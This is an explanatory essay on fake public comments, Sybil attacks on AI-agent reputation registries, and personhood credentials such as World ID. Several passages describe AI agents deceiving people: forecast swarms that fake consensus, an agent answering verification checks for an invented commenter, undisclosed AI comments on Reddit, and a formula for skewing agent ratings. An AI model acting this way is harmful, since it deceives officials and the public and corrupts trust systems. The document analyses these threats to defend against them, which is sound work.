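Reporters have learned more about a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, which used a different platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not consented to emails sent in their names. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* quotes one of them as saying, "This was forged." *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 emails came from a software company instead of from residents. The Bay Area Council,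 a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it was campaigning against the rules, but the council did not answer questions about what the money was for. After the complaints, the regulator's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year. Although 85 emails is far fewer than 20,000, a local board that seldom hears from anyone may notice even a few dozen.

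### Eighteen million fake comments without modern AI

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public to comment on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

A campaign funded by broadband companies paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents each. Its contractors were lead generators, businesses that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most made up the responses. Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process* adds that they often used the identities of real people, some of them dead. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies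 knew about the fraud. On the other side, one college student used a simple program to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

At 50 cents each, 20,000 comments would cost $10,000, which is very little for an industry facing new fees on its products. The student's comments cost almost nothing. Sending comments in bulk was already cheap years before ChatGPT, so a flood of them is not in itself a sign of AI.

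Language models make mass-produced comments more varied. Many of the 2017 comments were exact copies, and others came from templates. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million that a program had apparently assembled by swapping synonyms within the same sentences. These comments were worded differently, but the pattern was obvious once Kao grouped them.

Matthew Jensen, a researcher at the University of Oklahoma, has worked on software for finding such duplicates. He reports in *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that his team's method was more than 90% accurate, compared with 85% to 87% for existing ones. Generative AI then "changed everything", he says. ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can produce 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes, at any length and for any position. Filters for machine-written text lag behind the models and may also reject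 comments from real people.

Software can still group comments by the arguments they make, and Jensen's team is testing this. But comments that share an argument may come from one operator or from thousands of people who agree. Honest campaigns also have a reason to vary their letters, because agencies tend to discount form letters. An email that a model has personalised for a willing resident could look exactly like one it has written without any resident's agreement.

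### Do people discount voices that share a source?

Detecting duplicates matters less if officials would give the copies full weight anyway. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people notice when several opinions come from the same source, which should make those opinions weaker evidence.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave participants news articles on topics such as the prospects of Japan's economy. Four articles took one side and one took the other. The four cited different primary sources for some participants and the same primary source for others. Across four experiments, both groups were about equally confident in the majority's conclusion, even when they had just said that a consensus based on independent sources was more believable.

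That result may overstate how careless people are. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suspected that participants were unsure whether the four different sources were independent. Two economists may use the same government data, for instance. In four further experiments, the illusion appeared when the sources' independence was unclear. When the researchers made it clear that the sources were independent, participants usually gave more weight to the true consensus.

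Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used a task with a correct answer. Participants had to estimate a number, and four computers each produced an independent, imprecise estimate of it. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each averaging that estimate with a different one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the other three estimates from the averages.

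Suppose the first computer estimates 200 and the other three each estimate 100, so the average of the four is 125. Participants in the second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, and anyone who averaged those would answer 162.5. That answer gives the first computer's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap fully. Most had the arithmetic skills to get it right, and they did much better when the researchers drew their attention to the original estimates.

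Board members at the South Coast district had a harder task than these participants, who could see where each claim came from. Their question was also somewhat different. A board member who wants to know how many constituents object needs the emails to come from different people who really hold the opinions expressed, even if they didn't form those opinions independently. The experiments apply more directly to claims in the emails, such as how much a heat pump would cost. If 20,000 people got that figure from one campaign, their emails are evidence that they are worried but provide little evidence that the figure is right.

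Jensen also tested how the public reacts to floods of comments. He built a copy of the government's comment website for experiments with about 1,300 US citizens and added mass-produced comments for some of them. People who already felt strongly still commented and became more confrontational. The much larger group who were only aware of the issue were discouraged. False comments may therefore also reduce the number of real ones.

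### The forecast of AI swarms

Both California campaigns had human organisers and lasted for a limited time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues in January 2026, predicts more ambitious campaigns by groups of AI agents. These agents would have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. The paper warns that a swarm could join online communities and create the appearance of consensus there.

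This is a forecast based on separate pieces of evidence. The AISI test showed that one agent can run an author and a reviewer with separate roles, and that agents in different runs can leave each other instructions. Jensen's work shows that models can write thousands of distinct comments. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments under invented identities in a Reddit debating forum. The forum's users did not know this until the moderators told them in 2025. The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it, so these were not unsupervised agents.

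Nobody has yet documented a swarm that did all of this for months and changed a public decision. AI's part in the South Coast emails is unproven, so they don't count as an example. Earlier influence campaigns are also a reason for caution about the effects of swarms. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure had no measurable relationship to changes in attitudes or votes. Schroeder and colleagues' prediction seems more plausible for small forums and local consultations, where a few dozen convincing participants could be a majority.

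### Checking who commented

The most direct remedy is to make commenters prove who they are. Jensen lists puzzles meant to stop bots, confirmed email addresses and user accounts, and describes "a direct trade-off between access and assurance". Email confirmation would stop someone from using a real resident's email address without access to it, but not an operator who invents residents and controls their mailboxes. A planning scholar quoted by Planning Magazine suggests asking for a ZIP code, but a marketing list that includes names probably includes ZIP codes too.

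Several governments are moving towards such checks. The South Coast district is considering human verification for every comment. New Mexico's environment department changed its online portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent comments supporting a data centre's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). O'Reilly, a technology publisher, notes that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require human verification of electronic comments. Credentials that limit each person to one comment would go further, but they could not show whether a person had thought about the issue or just clicked a link.

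California also changed its law on 30 September 2026, when SB 1159 was signed. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person submitted information to a government agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments if they send about as many as a person ordinarily would. The new offence covers only fraud that uses AI, so someone who copied names from a marketing list into a form letter would have to be prosecuted under other laws. Agencies may use detection tools supplied by AI companies, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would not help with emails.

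Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have to invade commenters' privacy to tell which comments were genuine, and pointed out that people may speak at local meetings in California under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid a request or comment by declaring that an AI wrote it. The final law addresses part of the criticism by letting people use AI for their own comments. However, it gives officials no reliable way to tell a person from a program.

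### Sampling the commenters

An agency can check a random sample of commenters instead of all of them. This leaves most people alone and still lets them comment without an account. Two county commissioners in North Carolina did this informally by replying to emails that supported a gas pipeline and had also come through CiviClick. The supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

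The South Coast check failed more because people didn't reply than because 172 was too few. If everyone in a random sample of 100 replied, the agency could estimate the unauthorised share to within about ten percentage points. But if it had to contact 200 people to get 100 replies, and 60 of those denied writing their comments, the true share among the 200 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Staff would need to follow up by telephone or post until most people answered. Using telephone or post would also make the check harder to cheat, because an AI agent that controls a false commenter's email account can easily reply that the comment is genuine.

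A sample helps a board only if the results arrive before it votes. If the results cast doubt on the campaign, the board must then decide what to do with the rest of its emails, and discarding them all would also discard any from real residents.

### Comments as arguments instead of votes

Many federal officials believe that "comments are not votes," as Jensen summarises his interviews at six agencies. On this view, a comment matters for the information or reasoning in it, so a good argument is worth the same whether one person or 20,000 people send it, and a Sybil attack gains nothing.

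Jensen also found that political appointees and elected officials want to know the numbers, and they have some justification. The Brookings article points out that Congress never made clear whether agencies should consider public opinion in the comments or only look for useful information. Numbers can legitimately show public feeling, and a rule that thousands of households resent may be hard to enforce even if the arguments for it are good. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's new law, argues that the effort of commenting used to show that people cared. If AI removes that effort, he asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

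Comments were never a good way to count opinion, though. Even if 20,000 different residents had written to the South Coast district, they would have been about one in 850 of the people it serves, and only the ones a campaign had reached. A survey of a thousand randomly chosen residents would give a much better estimate of how many people objected. Public hearings are still worth keeping because a survey would show less about how strongly people felt.

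Judging comments by their arguments also leaves agencies with a workload problem. US federal agencies must respond to the substantive issues that commenters raise. Officials have mostly been able to ignore mass comments because these were repetitive or had little substance. If an operator uses a model to send 10,000 comments with different arguments and references, staff may have to read all of them to find the few that matter. Jensen suggests using AI to group and summarise comments, with an employee checking the results, but notes that the legality of this is untested.

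## Reputation scores in AI agent registries

A regulator that doubts the emails it receives can telephone a sample of residents, but an AI agent buying a translation from another agent for a few cents can't spend that much effort checking a stranger. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. In the third case, an agent's owner may know nothing about the other party.

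*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that a payment protocol called x402 handled more than 160 million payments by AI agents in the year before June 2026. Some developers want agents to choose trustworthy partners with a reputation system, which turns past ratings or behaviour into a score.

### How ERC-8004 works

A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, so no single company can alter it. ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping agents' reputations on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, and on compatible blockchains. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* describes three registries, which are programs on the blockchain that anyone can use.

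The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Clients, which can be people or other agents, leave scores in the reputation registry, with optional labels such as "uptime". The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work. As of mid-May 2026, nobody seems to have deployed it on the main networks.

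The reputation registry's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner and authorised managers cannot rate it. But the registry recognises them only by their blockchain accounts, and anyone can create a new account for free. One published version of the standard also required clients to get the agent's signed permission before rating it, though the working registries do not. That rule would stop rivals from leaving bad ratings, but an operator could give permission to its own sock puppets and refuse it to unhappy customers.

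The Ethereum standard acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents. It makes ratings public in a common format, and its designers expect others to build systems for judging which reviewers to trust.

### A study of 155,000 ratings

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Few of the 173,473 registered agents seemed ready to work. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file listing at least one service.

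The researchers looked for reviewers with a common operator by tracing who first funded their accounts. A new blockchain account is empty, and its owner normally needs some of the chain's currency to pay the fee for posting a rating. The first payment into the account is public. If account A made the first payment into B, and B made the first payment into C, the researchers put B and C in the same group. They also applied this rule across blockchains, and flagged reviewers who shared a source of funds with other reviewers.

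| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with any ratings left after removing flagged ones | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

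Across the three chains, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents would keep any ratings at all.

False ratings cost very little to post, with a median fee of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Most agents had few ratings, so a small number of false ones could change an agent's average. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, one extra rating of 100 would lift the median agent's average to 90.

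The registry does not enforce a scale. Labels can record anything from a score out of five to revenue in dollars, and the program averages whatever numbers it receives. An attacker can therefore move an agent's average to any target t with a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm, where n is the number of existing ratings and m is their average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Using the median instead of the mean would prevent this single-rating attack, but not an attack with many accounts.

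The sums at stake were also small. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. That is still 259 times the price of a rating, but the researchers did not establish that anyone had lost money because of a false score. They also did not show that language models ran the reviewers' accounts, since a simple script could have posted these ratings.

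### How many flagged reviewers were really connected?

A shared source of funds does not prove a shared operator. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that sells it to the public and may pay thousands of customers from one account. If ten such accounts each funded 100 unconnected reviewers, the rule would flag all 1,000.

Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were programs on the blockchain, which removes some shared services, but they describe no exception for exchanges and give no false-positive rate. A common source can be misleading. In their own registration data, one account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to different accounts. Someone who looked only at where the identities came from might have thought they belonged to one operator.

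The funding rule can also miss real groups. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. This is among the clearest cases in the study, but the rule alone would not have connected the accounts, because it ignores programs. The researchers had to trace who had run the program.

The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence than the funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that chain. Of those 21,863 ratings, 73% were exactly 70. Twenty unconnected customers of an exchange would be unlikely to do that, so the high share of flagged ratings on that chain is believable even if some reviewers were wrongly flagged.

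On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a description file when the study ended, so ordinary customers probably could not have found them through the registry. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. Some agents may offer free services, but these facts make it unlikely that most ratings came from paying customers, whoever funded the accounts.

The operators may not have meant to deceive anyone. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, which looks like promotion, but lowered them on BNB Smart Chain by about nine points. Some of the accounts may belong to automated services that grade every agent they find. Each service's ratings would still come from one operator and should count once, but they would not be fraudulent.

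Claimed payments did not help to separate good ratings from bad ones. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that came with a claimed proof of payment, or 92.6%, the same share as for ratings with no evidence of any dealings. They conclude that the claims are worthless because the registry does not check them. However, 669 of the 770 ratings carried a payment number, and each number matched a real transaction. All but one of those payments went to a single shared account that holds money until a job is finished, so they do not show which agent was paid.

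The rates could also be equal because the funding rule flags genuine customers as often as false ones. Testing this would require a sample of reviewers whose operators are known. Even a payment traced to the reviewed agent would be weak evidence that the reviewer is a genuine customer, because an operator who owns both can pay itself and lose only the fees.

### EigenTrust on a network of four

A reputation system can give more weight to ratings from trusted reviewers. This seems circular, because trust in those reviewers also comes from ratings. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, solved this problem for file-sharing networks by repeating a simple calculation until the scores stop changing.

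Suppose agent A has had good dealings only with B, and B has had three good dealings with A and one with X. X is an attacker that has created a fake agent, Y, so that they can praise each other. For each agent, EigenTrust subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, counts negative results as zero, and divides each result by the total of that agent's results. A therefore gives all its trust to B, while B gives three-quarters to A and a quarter to X. Because of the division, every agent has the same amount of trust to give, so X can't give Y a million points.

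In each round, every agent passes on the trust it holds in those proportions. If nothing else happened, a little trust would pass from B to X in every round and never return, so X and Y would end up with all the trust. EigenTrust prevents this by giving a fixed share of all trust in each round to agents chosen in advance as trustworthy. If A is the chosen agent and the share is 20%, A's new score is 0.8 × 0.75 × B's old score + 0.2, and B's is 0.8 × A's old score.

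All the trust starts at A. After one round, A has 20% and B has 80%. After two, A has 68%, B has 16% and X has 16%. The scores eventually settle at the values in the middle column below.

| | X has no fake agents | X creates Y | X creates 1,000 fake agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| B | 40.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| X | 8.2% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| All fake agents together | 0% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

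With no fake agents, X trusts nobody, so EigenTrust sends X's trust to A. The first fake agent doubles X's score by returning trust that X would otherwise lose. The other 999 add nothing, because the total depends on how much trust B passes on.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants worked together against it. But the method relies on the agents chosen in advance being honest. If A were dishonest, the calculation would send X's group a fifth of all trust in every round. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few such agents, such as the network's designers.

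### Why a fair-looking score cannot resist a Sybil attack

X's gain from Y is an example of a general problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that every symmetric reputation function lets people gain by inventing identities, except trivial functions such as one that gives everyone the same score. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the participants does not change their scores. Such a function uses only the pattern of ratings and gives nobody a special position.

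The proof relies on an attacker being able to copy the whole network. Suppose an agent with a poor score invents a false twin for every participant and copies every rating between them. The twin of the best-rated agent then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original. A symmetric function must give both the same score, so the attacker controls a top-rated agent. More complicated formulas do not help. *MeritRank* (2022) notes that even PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, cannot withstand Sybil attacks when it produces one global score.

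Asymmetric reputation functions measure trust from a chosen starting point, so even a perfect copy of the network receives no trust unless someone connected to that starting point trusts one of its members. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises Cheng and Friedman's finding that some asymmetric functions are sybilproof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* later proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting the most profitable attacks.

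A starting point is not enough by itself, since X still doubled its score. One alternative is to treat ratings as pipes of limited width and calculate how much trust could flow from A to X. B has had one good dealing with X, so if each good dealing adds one unit of width, X's score is at most one, however many friends it invents. As with SybilLimit, this protection depends on honest participants rarely trusting an attacker.

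When trust is calculated from one party's position, an agent no longer has a single score. It can be trusted from one position and unknown from another, and an honest newcomer with no connections gets no trust at all. ERC-8004 allows this approach, because anyone who asks for an agent's average rating must list the reviewers to include. But the standard doesn't specify how to choose them, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

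### Cheap pseudonyms

Bad ratings are of little use if an agent can return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem, which they called the social cost of cheap pseudonyms. As *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* puts it, "newcomers must be distrusted, which is inefficient".

Suppose an agent can take $20 for a job, deliver nothing and start again under another name for free. To remove the profit, the market has to make every new name cost at least $20, perhaps through an entry fee or a period of badly paid work. It can't charge only the cheats, because a returning cheat looks like an honest newcomer. If 95 of every 100 newcomers are honest, they pay $1,900 in total to deter the other five.

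EigenTrust follows the same logic and starts newcomers with no reputation. Under ERC-8004, however, an operator can avoid the period of distrust by buying an established agent, because identities are transferable and keep their ratings.

Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a free name that cannot be replaced, so that someone who ruins its reputation cannot start again under another. They showed how to create such names with standard cryptography, but somebody still has to make sure that nobody gets two. Proof that an operator is a unique human is meant to provide that check.

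### Deposits and fees

Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive, for example by requiring reviewers to put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. They have not tested this. A deposit costs the reviewer little if it is returned. $10 deposits on 100 false accounts tie up $1,000, but at 5% interest this costs the operator only about $4 a month. The deterrent is the risk of losing the deposit, which may be low because it can be hard to prove that an opinion was false.

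Deposits work better when someone can check the work. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion on a forum for Ethereum developers, the builder of AgentChain describes a deposit system in which a worker puts down money before returning the result of a computation. Anyone can dispute the result. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step, the system checks that step, and the loser forfeits the deposit. The builder says the system is already running. It could settle a dispute about whether an agent added a column of figures correctly, but it couldn't settle one about matters of taste, such as whether a translation was elegant.

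Fees that nobody gets back are harder to avoid, but honest reviewers pay them too. A one-dollar fee per rating would make 1,000 false ratings cost $1,000. But one dollar is more than the median paid agent on Base had ever earned, and few customers would pay that much to review a ten-cent service.

### Trust limits between known parties

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money agents can lose instead of trying to identify false ratings. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts each agent it knows, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The system reserves that trust until the job is done. A good or neutral rating releases it, while a bad rating uses it up.

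Suppose honest agents have extended only two links to an attacker's group, each with a limit of $10. They can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any moment. This stays true even if the attacker invents 10,000 agents that trust each other without limit, because every payment from an honest agent to the group has to cross one of the two links.

An attacker could also pose as a buyer and leave bad ratings to destroy trust between honest agents. It must first pay honest sellers and rate them well. If a payment can pass through at most four links, each dollar spent this way can destroy no more than three dollars of trust among honest agents.

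This remedy has the best experimental support of those compared here. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a network drawn from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, along with artificial payments. With up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Because the attacks were simulated, they did not test how easily a patient agent could persuade real businesses to trust it. Each new link of trust would put more money at risk.

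Approving a typical payment also costs 4 to 21 cents, which is a lot for a job worth a few cents. New sellers must pay one of the system's trusted founding members for their first link, so AgentValve still imposes the cost that Friedman and Resnick described.

### Binding agents to the people or firms behind them

If a registry recorded who ran each agent, it could count all endorsements from the same operator as one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent identity that includes a cryptographic link to a responsible human and a time limit on the agent's authority to act for that person. The paper supports the design with formal proofs, which depend on assumptions about the system and its attackers. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents similarly calls for each agent to have a verifiable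 identity and a record of who authorised its actions.

Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by verified identity or by shared funding, and limiting how much each group can affect a score. On BNB Smart Chain, the 20 accounts that wrote three-quarters of the ratings would then together have the influence of one reviewer. But the operators in their study had little reason to hide where their money came from. If registries penalised shared funding, an operator could buy coins separately for each account. Xiong and colleagues leave for future work any tests against attackers who adapt.

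Kroehl, whose company MolTrust sells identity services for agents, proposes limiting the share of influence any one participant or cluster can have. The system would infer the clusters from who endorses whom. MolTrust says its identity service has been running since March 2026, but the limits are still a plan. They would also miss an operator whose accounts never endorse each other.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how much a count can change when agents are grouped by owner. The site advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. In February, the security company Wiz found an exposed database that listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz also found that a simple program could register agents in huge numbers, and that people could post while posing as agents. A thousand agents agreeing on Moltbook might therefore have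 belonged to a thousand people or to one. There may also have been fewer than 17,000 owners, since that figure is a count of accounts and one person could have had several.

Binding agents to operators would be most useful where the operators are established firms that a customer can sue. It is weaker against someone who can set up ten companies or pay ten people to register agents in their names. It also doesn't make ratings independent if different firms' agents run on the same model, as with the AI-written peer reviews.

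## World ID and personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a unique person. If people had these credentials, a registry could tie agents to the people behind them without learning who those people are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) make the general case for them in *Personhood credentials*. The largest such system they counted was World ID, which scans people's irises.

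### The supporters' proposal

Adler and colleagues fear that websites overwhelmed by AI-run accounts will start demanding everyone's legal identity. They propose instead that an issuer, such as a government or a company, give each person at most one credential. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody could connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pooled their records.

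A forum could then allow one account per credential without learning anyone's name. A person it bans can't come back as a newcomer, which is the protection Friedman and Resnick wanted from irreplaceable names.

The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, as it was in 2024. The cryptography is safe only while no person or machine finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problems behind it.

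Douceur argued that only a central authority could rule out Sybil attacks. Adler and colleagues want several issuers instead, so that no single institution can shut a person out of online life. But someone with credentials from three issuers can open three accounts on a site that accepts them all. Adler and colleagues accept this because three fake accounts do much less damage than a hundred. That is true on a large forum, but three accounts could supply every approval in the earlier code-review example.

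Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. Adler and colleagues write that they do not endorse World ID or any other system.

### From iris to key

To get a full World ID, a person has to visit an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and both irises. The Orb must first check that a living person is in front of it. WorldDAO's *World ID Implementing PoP at Scale*, a copy of the project's older white paper, treats attempts to fool the scanner and mistakes in matching as separate sources of error.

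Software then turns the texture of each iris into a code of 12,800 ones and zeros and a mask that marks unreliable bits. Two photographs of the same eye rarely give identical codes, so the system calculates what share of the usable bits differ from each stored code. If that share is below a fixed threshold, the system treats the eyes as the same. Codes from different eyes differ in about half of their bits, as two random sequences would. According to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), the system repeats the comparison with the code rotated to 31 slightly different positions to allow for a tilted head.

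No single organisation is supposed to hold a complete iris code. The system splits each code into pieces that look random on their own, just as 12 can be split into 47 and −35. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists two universities, a research centre at Berkeley and a software company among the outside partners. Their computers can together check whether a newcomer matches anyone without reassembling the codes. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* adds that the only result is "match" or "no match", and that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of these computers.

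If there is no match, the person's phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key goes on a list of verified people. Coinlive reports that version 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced the single key with a record that can hold several, so someone can add a second device or replace a lost key and still count as one person.

When the person uses their World ID on a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a private key matching an entry on the list. Only someone with such a key could produce the proof. It reveals nothing else, so the site can't tell which of the millions of people on the list produced it.

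### One key, many pseudonyms

The site must also check whether this person has signed up before. In the original method, described in WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, the phone applies a hash function to the private key and a label for the site and the action, such as opening an account. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number. The same input always gives the same number, and nobody can feasibly work out the input from it. The number, called a nullifier, is the person's pseudonym for that action on that site.

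Suppose Ana joins a review site and her phone produces a nullifier beginning 4f9. If she tries to open a second account, her phone will produce 4f9 again and the site can refuse. On a dating site, the same key gives a nullifier beginning b21. Even if the two sites compare their records, they can't tell that 4f9 and b21 belong to the same person. Ana can't make up a nullifier, because the zero-knowledge proof also shows that it came from a key on the list.

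According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, the new version uses each nullifier only once. A site can still refuse a second sign-up, but it would presumably need an ordinary login to recognise Ana when she returns.

This separation fails if two services use the same label, because they then get the same number for Ana and can link her accounts. The Ethereum Foundation warns about this in its general guidance on such systems. It also warns that when several computers help calculate nullifiers, as in version 4.0, they could collude to recover the identifier behind a pseudonym.

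### Why false matches grow with enrolment

To enroll, a newcomer must not match anyone already enrolled. If two different people match by mistake with probability p, a newcomer will wrongly match at least one of N enrolled people with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

WorldDAO's *Biometrics* uses published error rates to compare two rules for deciding that a newcomer is already enrolled. The first requires a match on at least one iris, and the second requires a match on both. If a system wrongly matches 1.1 in every ten million pairs of single eyes, then p, the chance of wrongly matching two different people, is about 2.2 in ten million under the either-eye rule. Under the both-eyes rule, it is about 1.2 in a hundred trillion if the two eyes' errors are independent.

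| People already enrolled | Chance of wrongly rejecting the next person, either-eye rule | Same chance, both-eyes rule | Honest people wrongly rejected so far, both-eyes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 1 in 83 million | Almost certainly none |
| 17.9 million | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | About 2 |
| 8 billion | Practically 100% | 1 in 10,000 | About 390,000 |

According to the white paper, only the both-eyes rule can work for billions of people, and how well it works still depends heavily on the scanner. At the project's early, cautious estimate of one false match per million pairs of eyes, the system would wrongly reject about 32 million people by the time it had enrolled eight billion.

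The both-eyes rule makes cheating easier, because someone who comes back for a second credential needs only one eye to go unrecognised. The system in the table fails to recognise 0.014% of returning eyes, so a cheat would succeed about once in 3,600 attempts. A stricter system from the company NEC has fewer false matches but misses 4.5% of returning eyes, which gives the cheat a 9% chance. These chances don't grow as more people enrol, because the cheat only has to avoid matching one earlier scan. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* raises the concern that alcohol and eye disorders make scans less accurate. At enrolment, less accurate scans would be more likely to let a cheat through than to keep an honest newcomer out.

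John Daugman, the computer scientist whose iris codes World ID uses, is more optimistic about scale. His *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* cites US government tests that compared 1.2 trillion pairs of irises from two populations with no members in common. False matches fell from one in 3.4 million to one in two billion when the test allowed 30% of the bits to differ instead of 33%. He calculates that with a threshold of 29% on both eyes, 12 billion people would probably produce no false matches. Face recognition would be unworkable for this purpose because, at one false match per thousand comparisons, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to contain one.

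The risk of a false match is higher for some ethnic groups, because their irises have less random detail. Daugman estimates that, at one threshold, a one-eye system could enrol 134,000 people with the least detailed irises before a false match became likely, compared with 1.02 million people with the most detailed. That implies a false match rate nearly 60 times as high for the least detailed irises, and a West African sample was close to that end of the range. A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone but doesn't close this gap.

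### Documents, phone numbers and friends

An issuer can check uniqueness in other ways. Adler and colleagues discuss the main ones but give no prices, so the costs below are only relative.

| Method | Who can use it | Privacy | Cost of a second identity | Who can exclude people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Most people, but about 850 million have no official identification | The issuer sees a legal identity, but need not record which credential it gave that person | High if the state checks for duplicates, though some people have two passports | The state |
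| Phone number | People with a phone service | Sites can use the number to track people | Low, because virtual numbers are easy to get | Phone companies |
| Vouching | People who know existing members | The system learns who knows whom | The effort of joining a second social circle | Existing members |
| Iris scan | Nearly everyone who can reach a scanner | The system processes permanent facts about the body | High, because a cheat must fool the scanner or use somebody else's eyes | The scanner's operator, or a government that bans it |

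Phone numbers are the weakest evidence of uniqueness. Identity documents seem best for a local consultation, since the government already keeps records of its residents and is consulting only them. A worldwide review site has no such records.

Identity documents are hard to use privately. If anyone can repeat the calculation that turns a passport number into a pseudonym, the government can run every passport number through it and identify everyone. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by dividing the calculation among several computers, but its design still doesn't protect people from an issuer that tests its own identifiers.

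### One review per credential

A review implies that a person holds the account behind it, that this person counts only once, and that they wrote the review or at least believe it. A credential is good evidence that the holder is a person and counts once, but it is no evidence that the holder wrote or believes the review.

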